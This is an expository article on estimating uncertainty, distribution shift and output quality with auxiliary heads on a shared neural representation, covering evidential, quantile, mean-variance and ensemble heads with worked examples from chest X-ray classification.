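# Estimating uncertainty, distribution shift and output quality with auxiliary heads on a shared neural representation

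## Prediction heads on a shared representation, and what they estimate

A neural network that makes predictions usually has a large backbone, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers called the representation φ(x), and a small head, which turns φ(x) into an answer. In a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the backbone might have millions of weights in about a hundred layers, while the head is a single layer that takes a weighted sum of the entries of φ(x) and maps it to a probability.

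The backbone computes φ(x), and the task head uses it to compute the prediction f(φ(x)). Other small modules, called auxiliary heads, can take the same vector and compute g(φ(x)), an estimate of something about the prediction or the image. Researchers usually call g a probe when its input is the internal activations of a trained network with frozen weights.

Prediction heads are attractive mainly because they need less compute, memory and storage than the standard alternative, a deep ensemble. An ensemble consists of several complete networks, trained separately for the same task, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, state that M networks need M times the compute, memory and storage of one, and that five is a common choice. With heads, the backbone runs once per input and each head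 adds little to these requirements. Developers can also attach a head to an existing network without retraining it. *Gaokerena* (2026), a paper on small Persian medical language models, uses a head for this reason. Its head takes attention maps and token probabilities from a frozen language model and predicts whether each factual claim in an answer is supported or made up. This takes a single pass and very few extra parameters, whereas methods based on consistency need the model to answer the same question several times.

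### Joint training, frozen backbones and stopped gradients

Developers can train the heads together with the backbone by minimising a sum of losses,

L = L_task(f(φ(x)), y) + λ · L_aux(g(φ(x)), t),

where y is the correct answer, t is whatever the auxiliary head should predict, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Both terms depend on φ, so both change the backbone. This can help, if the auxiliary loss makes the backbone keep information that the task alone would let it drop, and it can hurt, if the two losses pull φ in different directions. The other option is to train the backbone on the task, freeze it, and fit only g. The task predictions then stay exactly as they were, and g has to make do with the representation it gets.

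A stopped gradient gives something in between. Write sg[φ(x)] for a copy of φ(x) that has the same value but counts as a constant when the training algorithm computes derivatives. A head that takes sg[φ(x)] as input learns from the representation without changing it, while the task loss goes on changing the backbone. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, used this device for their "epinet", a small network σ that takes the representation and a random vector z and adds its output to that of the base network μ:

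f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(sg[φ(x)], z).

The more the sum varies with z, the more uncertainty further data could remove. Training with the stopped gradient more reliably gave models that performed well on new data, and the experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used a frozen pretrained base network. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to regression, where one head predicts the mean of an outcome and another predicts its spread. One of its two changes to the usual training stops the spread head's gradient from reaching the shared weights.

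Evidence is mixed on whether to train the shared part and the heads together or in sequence. *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (Achrack, Kellerman and Barzilay, 2020) compares the two approaches. Its method trains the shared part and several heads at once, each head with its own loss, while an older method trains the shared part once and then adds heads in turn. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, joint training reached 67.9% accuracy against 60.9%, and its probabilities matched observed frequencies better. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap was small (87.5% against 86.1%), and the jointly trained network's probabilities matched observed frequencies less well. The older method also gives every head the same loss, so these differences cannot be attributed to joint training alone.

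### Three questions about one X-ray

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia detection model on images from its own scanner, and a second hospital adopts it. The second hospital has two scanners, one of the same make and one from another manufacturer. For each image, the staff might want to know how uncertain the prediction is, whether the image is unlike the training data, and whether the output is good. "Good" means correct for a classifier, but could mean accurate and complete for a written report.

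The answers can differ, as three imaginary patients show. Ana's image comes from the familiar machine and has a faint shadow that radiologists would disagree about. The network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.5, so the prediction is very uncertain although nothing about the image is strange. Ben's image comes from the unfamiliar machine and has odd contrast, but his pneumonia is obvious, and the network gives it a probability of 0.97. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs should go off even though the output is right. Carla is healthy, but the network gives her a 0.96 probability of pneumonia, based on an ordinary-looking image from the familiar machine. It has relied on some pattern that accompanied pneumonia in the training data, and the staff can't detect this error from the prediction's low uncertainty or the familiar input.

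Cases like Carla's do occur. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. For one network, they drew heat maps of the image regions behind its most confident predictions of pneumothorax (air around the lung). The map centred on the upper right lung field in 15 of 18 correct predictions. It also centred there in all eight confident false positives, although there was no pneumothorax in that area. The counts are very small, and the authors call the heat maps suggestive.

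When a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, on average. For example, nine in ten answers with probability 0.9 are right. Uncertainty and correctness no longer match when the probabilities are inaccurate, or when the output is a paragraph of text with no single probability.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Ana's 0.5 could reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and which more data cannot remove, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data can remove. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that predicts whether a randomly chosen person would call a drawing a "rabbit" or a "duck" and gives each label probability 0.5. If two people label the drawing and it is ambiguous, each of the four pairs of labels has probability 0.25, and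 the first person's label leaves the second at 0.5. If everyone would agree and the network lacks data, rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck have probability 0.5 each, and the first label determines the second.

A head that outputs one probability gives 0.5 in both situations. Telling the situations apart requires predictions that can vary together, for example by using a random input like z or several heads trained on resampled data (bootstrapped heads).

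Aleatoric uncertainty is roughly a property of the data and epistemic uncertainty a property of the model, as Achrack and colleagues describe them. But the split is a modelling convention, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, because the same variability can count as either depending on the class of models and the features available. For example, Ana's shadow may be ambiguous from the front but clear from the side. If a frozen backbone φ discards information, the effect of that information is indistinguishable from noise in any head's input. More training data for the head won't remove this uncertainty, though retraining the backbone might.

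### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a head and the data it receives in use. Let p(x) denote the distribution of inputs, p(y) that of correct answers, p(y|x) that of correct answers given an input, and p(x|y) that of inputs given a correct answer. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same, for example because a new hospital's patients are older. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same, for example because pneumonia is more common at the new hospital but looks the same when it occurs. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, for example because the new hospital's radiologists count faint shadows as pneumonia and the old hospital's did not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses roughly equivalent medical terms, which are population,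 prevalence and annotation shift.

They treat a change of scanner separately, as acquisition shift. The patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly, stays the same, but the new scanner turns it into an image differently. Others, including *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), list scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. This is correct as long as p(y|x) does not change. It does change if the new scanner shows healthy tissue in the shade of grey that fluid had on the old one, because the same pixels then represent something different.

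Label shift can make a predicted probability wrong even when every image looks ordinary. Suppose the network correctly gives an image a 0.5 probability of pneumonia at a hospital where 10% of patients have it. For the same image at a hospital where 30% do, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), about 3.9, so the correct probability is 0.79. This correction is easy if the new prevalence is known. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most difficult form of shift, because the predictive mechanism has changed. If p(x) stays the same under concept shift, the outputs of every head have the same distribution before and after, so only new labels can reveal the shift.

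The best signal for detecting a shift depends on the kind of shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests to compare batches of images with a reference set, based on either the task model's outputs or the representations. Tests on outputs were much better at detecting changes in prevalence. But when the mix of scanners changed in batches of 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of the shifts, while tests on representations from trained networks detected at least 80%. These tests use whole batches, and detecting a shift is harder with a head that scores one image at a time.

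### AUROC, ECE and PRR on ten answers

Take ten answers, each given at 0.8 confidence, of which six are correct. Stated confidence is 0.8, observed accuracy is 0.6, and the gap is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) generalises this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

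This example has one bin and an ECE of 0.2. Lowering every confidence to 0.6 reduces ECE to zero, but the scores still don't distinguish the four wrong answers from the six correct ones, because all ten scores are equal.

AUROC measures how well a score picks out the positive cases, which here are the wrong answers. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so the ten equal scores get 0.5, which is chance. If an auxiliary head instead gives each answer a different uncertainty score, the answers might be, from most to least uncertain, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83. Halving all the scores would not change this, because AUROC depends only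 on their order.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) asks what happens if someone acts on the ranking. Reject answers one by one, most uncertain first, and record the accuracy of those that remain. After four rejections five of the remaining six are right. An oracle would have rejected exactly the four wrong ones, and random rejection would on average have left accuracy at 0.6. Averaging each curve over zero to nine rejections gives A,

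PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random) = (0.811 − 0.6) / (0.887 − 0.6) ≈ 0.74.

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle and 0 matches chance. PRR also works when outputs are graded by quality instead of marked right or wrong. Papers differ in how far along the curve they average, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

It matters which of these a study reports. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two classifiers from one American hospital on data from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the eight findings shared with Stanford, one network's AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the decision threshold tuned on the original hospital's data, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although its AUROC for edema there was still above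 0.82. Overall, between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on network and site. The distance between a network's output and its threshold, a simple measure of confidence, separated correct flags from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69.

A low ECE can mislead too. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues moved to MIMIC-CXR had an ECE of 0.022 for pneumothorax, but its average confidence on the cases it got wrong was 0.83. The ECE was low because the network made few mistakes. Turning a score into a trustworthy probability, or into a set of answers with guaranteed coverage (conformal prediction), is a separate step from getting the ranking right.

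### Heads cannot separate what the representation merges

If two inputs have the same shared representation, φ(x) = φ(x′), then every head g gives them the same output, g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)), because g is a function. Using a larger head or training it on more data doesn't change this.

The lowest squared error any head can achieve comes from outputting the average of its target over all the inputs that share a representation. Suppose 90 X-rays from the old scanner, all read correctly, and 10 from the new one, all misread, are mapped to the same vector. A head that estimates correctness has to give all 100 the same number, and 0.9 minimizes the squared error. That estimate is perfectly calibrated over the 100 images but too high by 0.9 for each of the 10 from the new scanner.

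Inputs with similar but not identical representations are also hard to separate. If L is the steepest slope of the head g, then |g(φ(x)) − g(φ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, so the head's outputs for two nearby vectors can differ substantially only if the head is steep, and a steep head also magnifies irrelevant differences.

One way to loosen this constraint is to give the head the raw input as well as the last hidden layer, as Osband and colleagues did with their epinet in some experiments. The constraint then applies to the two together, which is much less restrictive, but the head has to learn what matters in the raw input.

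Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues have indirect evidence that training for a single task loses information of this kind. They varied the proportion of women among the patients, which has little bearing on pneumonia, and tested whether the change could be detected from a network's representations. With representations from the pneumonia classifier, the test failed to detect a drop from 44% to 25% women in one dataset, even with large batches. With encoders trained without labels, it detected 85% of such shifts on average from 250 images, and all of them from 1,000. The test used only the 32 directions in which the representations varied most, so the classifier may have kept some information about the patient's sex in the other directions, which a trained head could still use.

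## Heads that output a distribution

The pneumonia network's probability already describes a spread of outcomes, since a probability of 0.5 means the patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not. A head that predicts a quantity as a single number doesn't describe the spread. If it estimates from an X-ray that a patient will stay in hospital for five days, the staff can't tell whether to expect four to six days or one to twenty. The simplest remedy is to give the head more outputs, which together describe a distribution.

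### Mean-variance heads

A mean-variance head outputs a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted variance σ²(x). Its training data contain one outcome y per input, and its loss is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of a normal density with that mean and variance. Raising σ² reduces the penalty for errors in the second term but increases the first term.

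For a fixed μ(x), the best variance σ²(x) equals the expected squared error at x, m = E[(y − μ(x))² | x]. If v stands for σ²(x), the expected loss is ½ log v + m/(2v), and its derivative with respect to v is (v − m)/(2v²). The loss therefore falls until v reaches m and rises afterwards. The argument does not assume that the outcomes follow a normal distribution.

The expected squared error has two components:

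m = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − μ(x))².

Suppose patients with a certain kind of image stay eight days on average, with a variance of 4, and the network predicts a mean of five. The best σ² is then 4 + 3² = 13, of which 4 is noise and 9 comes from the network's bias. More data or a better backbone might remove the bias, but the head outputs only the total. People often call σ² the aleatoric uncertainty, but it equals the noise variance only where the predicted mean is correct.

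Overfitting makes σ² too small, because a network that has memorised its training outcomes makes almost no errors on them, and a variance head trained on the same cases learns from those tiny errors. Fitting the variance on held-out cases avoids this. Joint training can also harm the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so the mean receives only weak corrections where the predicted variance is large. If the network fits a group of patients badly early in training, the predicted variance for that group grows, and the mean then improves very slowly. Training the mean first with ordinary squared error, and then the variance on a frozen backbone, prevents this.

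### Quantile heads

A mean and a variance describe a skewed distribution poorly. Hospital stays can't be negative, for example, and a few last for months. A quantile head instead outputs q, an estimate of the value that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability τ. Its loss is the pinball loss:

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is a day too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is a day too high has a loss of 0.1. A small increase in q lowers the loss at rate τ when y is above q and raises it at rate 1 − τ when y is below q. If F(q) is the probability that y falls below q given x, the two effects balance when τ(1 − F(q)) = (1 − τ)F(q), which simplifies to F(q) = τ.

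Heads for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 give an interval that contains 90% of outcomes if both quantiles are correct. If the heads are trained separately, the predicted lower quantile can exceed the upper one. A head that outputs the lower quantile and a positive width avoids this problem. The interval may still contain fewer than 90% of outcomes on new data, and conformal prediction corrects this by using held-out cases to adjust the interval.

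The best quantiles at x don't depend on μ(x), so its bias doesn't affect them. But a quantile head has its own estimation errors, and its output doesn't reveal them. It gives an interval of the same form whether the training data contained ten similar images or ten thousand.

### Evidential heads

Evidential heads are supposed to supply this missing information by outputting a distribution over probabilities. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) set out the standard version in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*. For K classes, the head outputs K non-negative numbers e₁, …, e_K, called evidence. Adding one to each gives the parameters α_k = e_k + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the α_k, the predicted probability of class k is α_k/S and the uncertainty is u = K/S.

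With two classes, evidence (0, 0) gives a predicted probability of 0.5 and u = 1. The Dirichlet distribution is then flat, so every probability of pneumonia is equally plausible. Evidence (49, 49) also gives 0.5, but u is 0.02 and the distribution is concentrated near 0.5. A single pass through one network therefore seems to distinguish a lack of data from an ambiguous image.

This arithmetic is correct for a coin. If we start from a flat distribution, each toss adds one to the parameter of the face that came up. After N tosses, u = 2/(N + 2), which correctly shrinks as N grows. But an evidential head learns to output whatever evidence minimises the loss rather than counting observations, so the meaning of u depends on the loss.

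The standard loss is the expected squared distance between the label and a probability vector drawn from the head's distribution, plus λ times a penalty that grows as the distribution departs from a flat one. If p̂_k is the predicted probability of class k, the expected squared distance is

Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1).

For fixed predictions, the second sum falls as S grows. Minimising the data term therefore pushes the evidence up without limit, however small the training set is, and only the penalty counteracts this.

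### Why single labels cannot identify epistemic uncertainty

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that changing the loss won't easily fix this. A head can learn the true class probabilities from labels because the labels are sampled from them. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need samples from that distribution. No such data exist, because each input has one fixed set of true class probabilities.

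They prove that if the loss is an ordinary convex loss averaged over the head's distribution, with no penalty, the best distribution always puts all its mass on one point. For example, if a coin landed heads in two of three tosses, the best distribution would express complete certainty that the probability of heads is 2/3.

A penalty prevents this, but then λ determines the uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a wide class of evidential losses leads to. Take the version with log loss and a penalty for departing from a prior Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₀. For one label y, the loss is lowest at the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after 1/λ observations of y. Averaging over the labels that occur at x gives

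Dir(α₀ + η(x)/λ),

where η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data converges to this distribution. For two classes, a flat prior and λ = 0.01, the parameters always sum to 102, so u is about 0.02. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.17. The value is the same for clear and ambiguous images, and it doesn't go to zero even with infinite data. The squared-error loss also leads to a fixed distribution, though without such a simple formula.

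Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, even though the noise in the data stayed the same.

Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, should shrink as the training set grows. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure it as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which ensembles estimate from the disagreement among their members. They prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if the model class contains the true model and some regularity conditions hold. Refitting the model on bootstrapped data estimates it correctly in the limit.

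In their original critique, Bengs and colleagues claimed that uncertainty fails to decrease with more data if λ is too small, and fails to vanish if λ is too large. According to Shen and colleagues, both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0 instead of −∞. With the correct value, the first claim no longer holds, but the second holds for every positive λ, not only large ones.

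The simulations in the 2022 paper are also weaker evidence than the theory. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, on a scale from 0 to about 10. The results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses. For example, λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and λ = 10 with 10,000 tosses both give 6.53. A penalty applied once to the whole data set should produce this pattern, but evidential training applies the penalty once per example, so its weight relative to the data never declines as examples are added.

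Evidential heads for regression can't learn from the data alone how to divide uncertainty between noise and epistemic variance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a head with four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, where γ is the predicted mean. The usual estimate of the noise variance is β/(α − 1), and that of the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). Averaged over the head's uncertainty, the density of a single outcome depends only on γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, setting ν = 1 and β = 1 gives a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, while ν = 1/3 and β = 1/2 give 0.5 and 1.5. For the same γ, both choices assign the same density to every possible outcome, so only the regulariser can distinguish between them. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) has a general theorem about this type of loss, which Shen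 and colleagues summarise as showing that the best distribution is not unique.

### Replies from the evidential side

Defenders of evidential heads have mostly tried to repair them. Tang and colleagues blame the standard penalty for ignoring evidence for the correct class, which lets the network inflate that evidence without limit and produce high evidence even for random noise. They penalise evidence for all classes, cap it with a redesigned last layer, and report better detection of unfamiliar inputs. But their loss combines squared error with a penalty, applied to every example, for departing from a flat distribution, and Shen and colleagues had already covered losses of this form. The loss does not make the uncertainty on familiar images fall as the training set grows.

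*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges the critiques and replies that a more flexible distribution and a different loss reduce the problems empirically, in that the scores work better. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics accept that evidential scores can be useful. They argue that S tends to be large for familiar inputs and can be smaller elsewhere, so evidential heads can detect unfamiliar inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, making λ smaller always improved detection, even though λ has nothing to do with how much the network has learned.

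Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, concede that standard evidential training learns only the class probabilities, while the setting 1/λ fixes the uncertainty. They replace 1/λ with n · p̂(x), where n is the size of the training set and p̂(x) is a separate estimate of the density of training inputs near x. Evidence then grows with the amount of data and shrinks in sparse regions. They prove that the distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities if the density and class probability estimates both converge to the true values.

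That is an improvement, but the epistemic part now comes from the density estimate, not from the head trained on labels. Density estimation is hard in many dimensions, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier evidential methods based on it may perform poorly even at moderate dimension. The scale of the counts is also arbitrary, because a density must be multiplied by a volume to give a count, and the formula omits the volume. Measuring each of ten input features in units half as large would divide every count by 1,024.

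Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on random subsets of the data and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network thus learns from a sample of probability vectors for each input, which single labels don't provide. It still needs only one pass at test time, but training takes more compute. In their tests, distillation methods of this kind beat the older evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

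### Two coins and repeated labels

The two readings of the rabbit–duck drawing correspond to two coins. One is known to be fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has checked which. Uncertainty about the next toss is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the other.

When a group of images looks alike to the head, one label per image can't show whether the labels are random or fixed. Each image might be equally likely to get either of two labels, or half the images might always get one label and the rest always get the other. Both cases produce about half of each label, so no loss function and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Labeling each image twice, independently, solves the problem because an image's two labels would differ about half the time in the first case and never in the second.

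Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use this idea to define when a split between the two uncertainties is meaningful. Their predictor f outputs a mixture, meaning a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. Let [x] be the group of all inputs that receive the same output as x, and let f*(x′) be the true class probabilities of an input x′. As x′ varies over the group, f*(x′) varies too, and its distribution is called the Bayes mixture, f*([x]). The predictor is higher-order calibrated if

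f(x) = f*([x]) for every x.

Ordinary calibration only requires the average of the predicted mixture to match the average of the true one. A predictor could therefore be calibrated even if it predicted a bag of fair coins when half the coins were two-headed and half were two-tailed.

Write p for a probability vector drawn from the predicted mixture, p̄ for the average of these vectors, and H for entropy. The usual decomposition is

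H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)]),

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric estimate and the bracket is the epistemic estimate. The decomposition theorem by Ahdritz and colleagues states that, under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over [x]. The epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the true class probabilities in [x] from their mean. The proof is short. If the predicted and true mixtures are identical, any average over one equals the same average over the other.

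The bag of fair coins has one bit of total entropy, all of it aleatoric. The bag of two-faced coins also has one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A bag with equal numbers of fair and two-faced coins has half a bit of each kind of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is the variation among inputs the predictor treats as identical. It needn't shrink as 1/n, because training the head on more data can't help it distinguish images that have the same representation. Higher-order calibration also doesn't guarantee that a predictor is informative. A head that outputs the same mixture for every X-ray can satisfy the definition if that mixture is right for the whole population.

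### Training on pairs of answers

Nobody observes f*(x) directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use k independent labels per input. A predictor is k-th-order calibrated if it correctly predicts the distribution of these sets of labels within each group. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

Johnson and colleagues introduced the case k = 2 in 2024. Ahdritz and colleagues describe Johnson and colleagues' method as training a model to predict pairs of answers with a standard classification loss such as cross-entropy. For pneumonia, a head could output the probabilities that both radiologists report it, that neither does, and that they disagree.

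Let p be the true probability that a radiologist would report pneumonia in a given image. Two independent readers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the disagreement rate in a group of images is 2E[p(1 − p)]. Suppose the network gives a group an average probability of 0.5, and the readers disagree on 30% of its images. Then E[p(1 − p)] is 0.15. The total variance of a single label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the remaining 0.10 is the variance of p between images. The uncertainty is therefore 60% aleatoric and 40% epistemic. Both readers report pneumonia in 35% of the images and neither does in another 35%, so if one reader reports it, the other does with probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If all the uncertainty were aleatoric, that probability would be 0.5.

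Paired labels also help when a frozen backbone has discarded information. Two readers of the same image both see that information, so their labels agree more often than they would if all the uncertainty were noise. The head can learn from this extra agreement how much information is missing on average.

Two labels are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty measured by 4p(1 − p), a common alternative to entropy for two classes, but estimating Shannon entropy takes more. For the full mixture, Ahdritz and colleagues bound the additional error by K/(2√k), where K is the number of classes and k is the number of labels. With two classes and 100 labels, the bound is 0.1. The number of examples their general method needs grows roughly as K^k, but only linearly in k for two classes.

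They also give a method that leaves the trained classifier unchanged. It groups inputs with similar predictions, collects k labels for each input in a calibration set, and uses the observed label frequencies in each group as the predicted mixture. They tested it on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They formed 100 groups based on the class and confidence predicted by a network trained on ordinary single labels, then used half the photographs for calibration and half for testing. The error in the aleatoric estimate fell as k increased, with a clear gain beyond k = 2. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people still recognised easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely blurry or ambiguous.

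Repeated labels aren't always available. Whether a patient recovers, for example, can be observed only once. Two radiologists can label the same X-ray, but their labels aren't independent if one has seen the other's report or both learned the same mistaken rule. They will then agree too often, and the method will count some aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

The guarantee also applies only to averages over a group, in the population that supplied the calibration data. If a new scanner adds different images to the group, the old mixture may no longer describe the group, even if two independent radiologists labelled every calibration image. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether their method can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

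## Disagreement between heads

A single head trained on one label per input can't estimate epistemic uncertainty, but a group of heads sometimes can. A last-layer ensemble consists of several heads for the same task on one shared representation. If the heads all fit the training data but make different predictions for a new X-ray, the training data don't determine the answer, though more data might.

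### Why heads differ where data are thin

Suppose ten heads predict the length of a hospital stay from an X-ray, each trained on its own random resample of the patients. One kind of X-ray occurs 100 times in the training data and another kind occurs four times. If stays within each kind have a standard deviation of 4 days, the average stay varies across resamples with a standard deviation of about 4/√100 = 0.4 days for the common kind and 4/√4 = 2 days for the rare kind. Heads that can fit each kind separately will therefore differ about five times as much on the rare kind.

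For linear heads trained with squared error on resampled data, the variance between heads at x is approximately

σ² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x),

where σ² is the noise variance and each row of Φ is the representation of one training example. The variance is large if φ(x) points in a direction that few training examples share, and doubling the number of examples of every kind halves it. The formula contains only representations, so feature collapse can make the heads agree about an unfamiliar X-ray and hide the uncertainty.

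Random starting weights can have a similar effect even if every head trains on the same data. Suppose φ(x) has two entries, and the second is zero for every training image. A linear head outputs w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. Each training step changes w₂ in proportion to φ₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value while all heads learn the same w₁. For a new image with φ(x) = (1, 3), two heads that started with w₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5 give outputs that differ by 3.

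### The mutual-information score

For numerical predictions, the standard deviation across heads is a natural measure of disagreement. For classifiers, the usual measure is the mutual information between the label and the choice of head. If head k predicts class probabilities p_k, and p̄ is the average over K heads, the score is

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k).

The quantity I is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition described earlier, with the heads in place of the predicted mixture. If two heads both give pneumonia a probability of 0.5, their average is also 0.5, each head and the average have an entropy of 1 bit, and I is 0. If the heads instead give 0.9 and 0.1, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each head's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so I is about 0.53 bits. I is much smaller when the heads disagree less, at about 0.03 bits for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

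*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example where this difference determines the best action. An agent chooses repeatedly among A slot machines. It knows that all but one pay out at random half the time, and that the other pays out either always or never, with equal probability. Every machine has a 0.5 chance of paying out on the next play, but trying the other machine once reveals whether to stay with it forever. An agent with only the single-play probabilities can't tell which machine is worth testing, and its expected loss grows in proportion to A.

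### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) popularized bootstrapped heads, also for agents that have to explore. A DQN is a network that estimates the total reward the agent will collect for each action it could take. The bootstrapped version has K heads on shared layers. For each experience, the algorithm draws one random bit per head, equal to 1 with probability p, and a head trains on the experience only if its bit is 1. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains that the algorithm also divides the gradients by K. At the start of each game, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the end, so it pursues one plausible strategy consistently. In the 2016 experiments, picking a new head at every step or following the majority vote did not produce efficient exploration.

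Surprisingly, the method also worked with p = 1, where all heads train on the same data. *Shared Learning* (2017) describes independent starting weights as more important than separate samples, and *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* sets p = 1 to save computation.

This may not carry over to classifiers with a shared backbone, for two reasons. First, the heads in the experiment that tested p = 1 shared no layers. Second, each head's training target is the observed reward plus the head's own estimate of future reward, so heads with different starting weights have different targets even for the same experience, whereas classification heads all have the same labels. Resampling is still used. For example, *HumanoidNDM* (2026) trains several heads on bootstrap samples to predict the movements of a humanoid robot.

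### Fixed random priors and the epinet

Resampling fails where there are no data at all. Suppose each head estimates a single number w for one kind of image, from n outcomes y_i with noise variance 1. Instead of resampling, we add fresh noise ε_ik of variance 1 to each outcome for each head k, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls w towards zero. Head k minimises

Σ_i (w − y_i − ε_ik)² + w².

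The solution is w_k = Σ_i (y_i + ε_ik)/(n + 1), and its variance across heads is n/(n + 1)². This variance is about 0.01 for n = 99 and 0.25 for n = 1, but 0 for n = 0. The heads therefore agree perfectly on a kind of image that does not occur in their training data, because they all output zero.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes a remedy in which each head outputs the sum of a trainable function g_k and a random function p_k that stays fixed during training. The penalty applies only to g_k, so in the example it pulls w towards the random number p_k instead of zero. If the p_k have variance 1, the variance across heads becomes 1/(n + 1), which is 1 for n = 0, 0.5 for n = 1 and 0.01 for n = 99. Bayes' rule gives the same variances if w has a standard normal prior.

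In a neural network, g_k learns to cancel p_k on the training data. On other inputs the cancellation usually fails, so the heads disagree, but it may also generalise to inputs where they should disagree. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on which random functions the designer chooses, and the 2018 paper leaves open which ones suit deep reinforcement learning.

The epinet uses the same idea with a continuous range of heads. It adds to a base network a small network that takes a random input z. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z picks one of K members. In the epinet, z is a vector of normally distributed numbers, and the added network is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random part. Osband and colleagues prove that for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a suitably perturbed loss, the spread of predictions over z approaches the exact Bayesian answer as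 z gets more dimensions.

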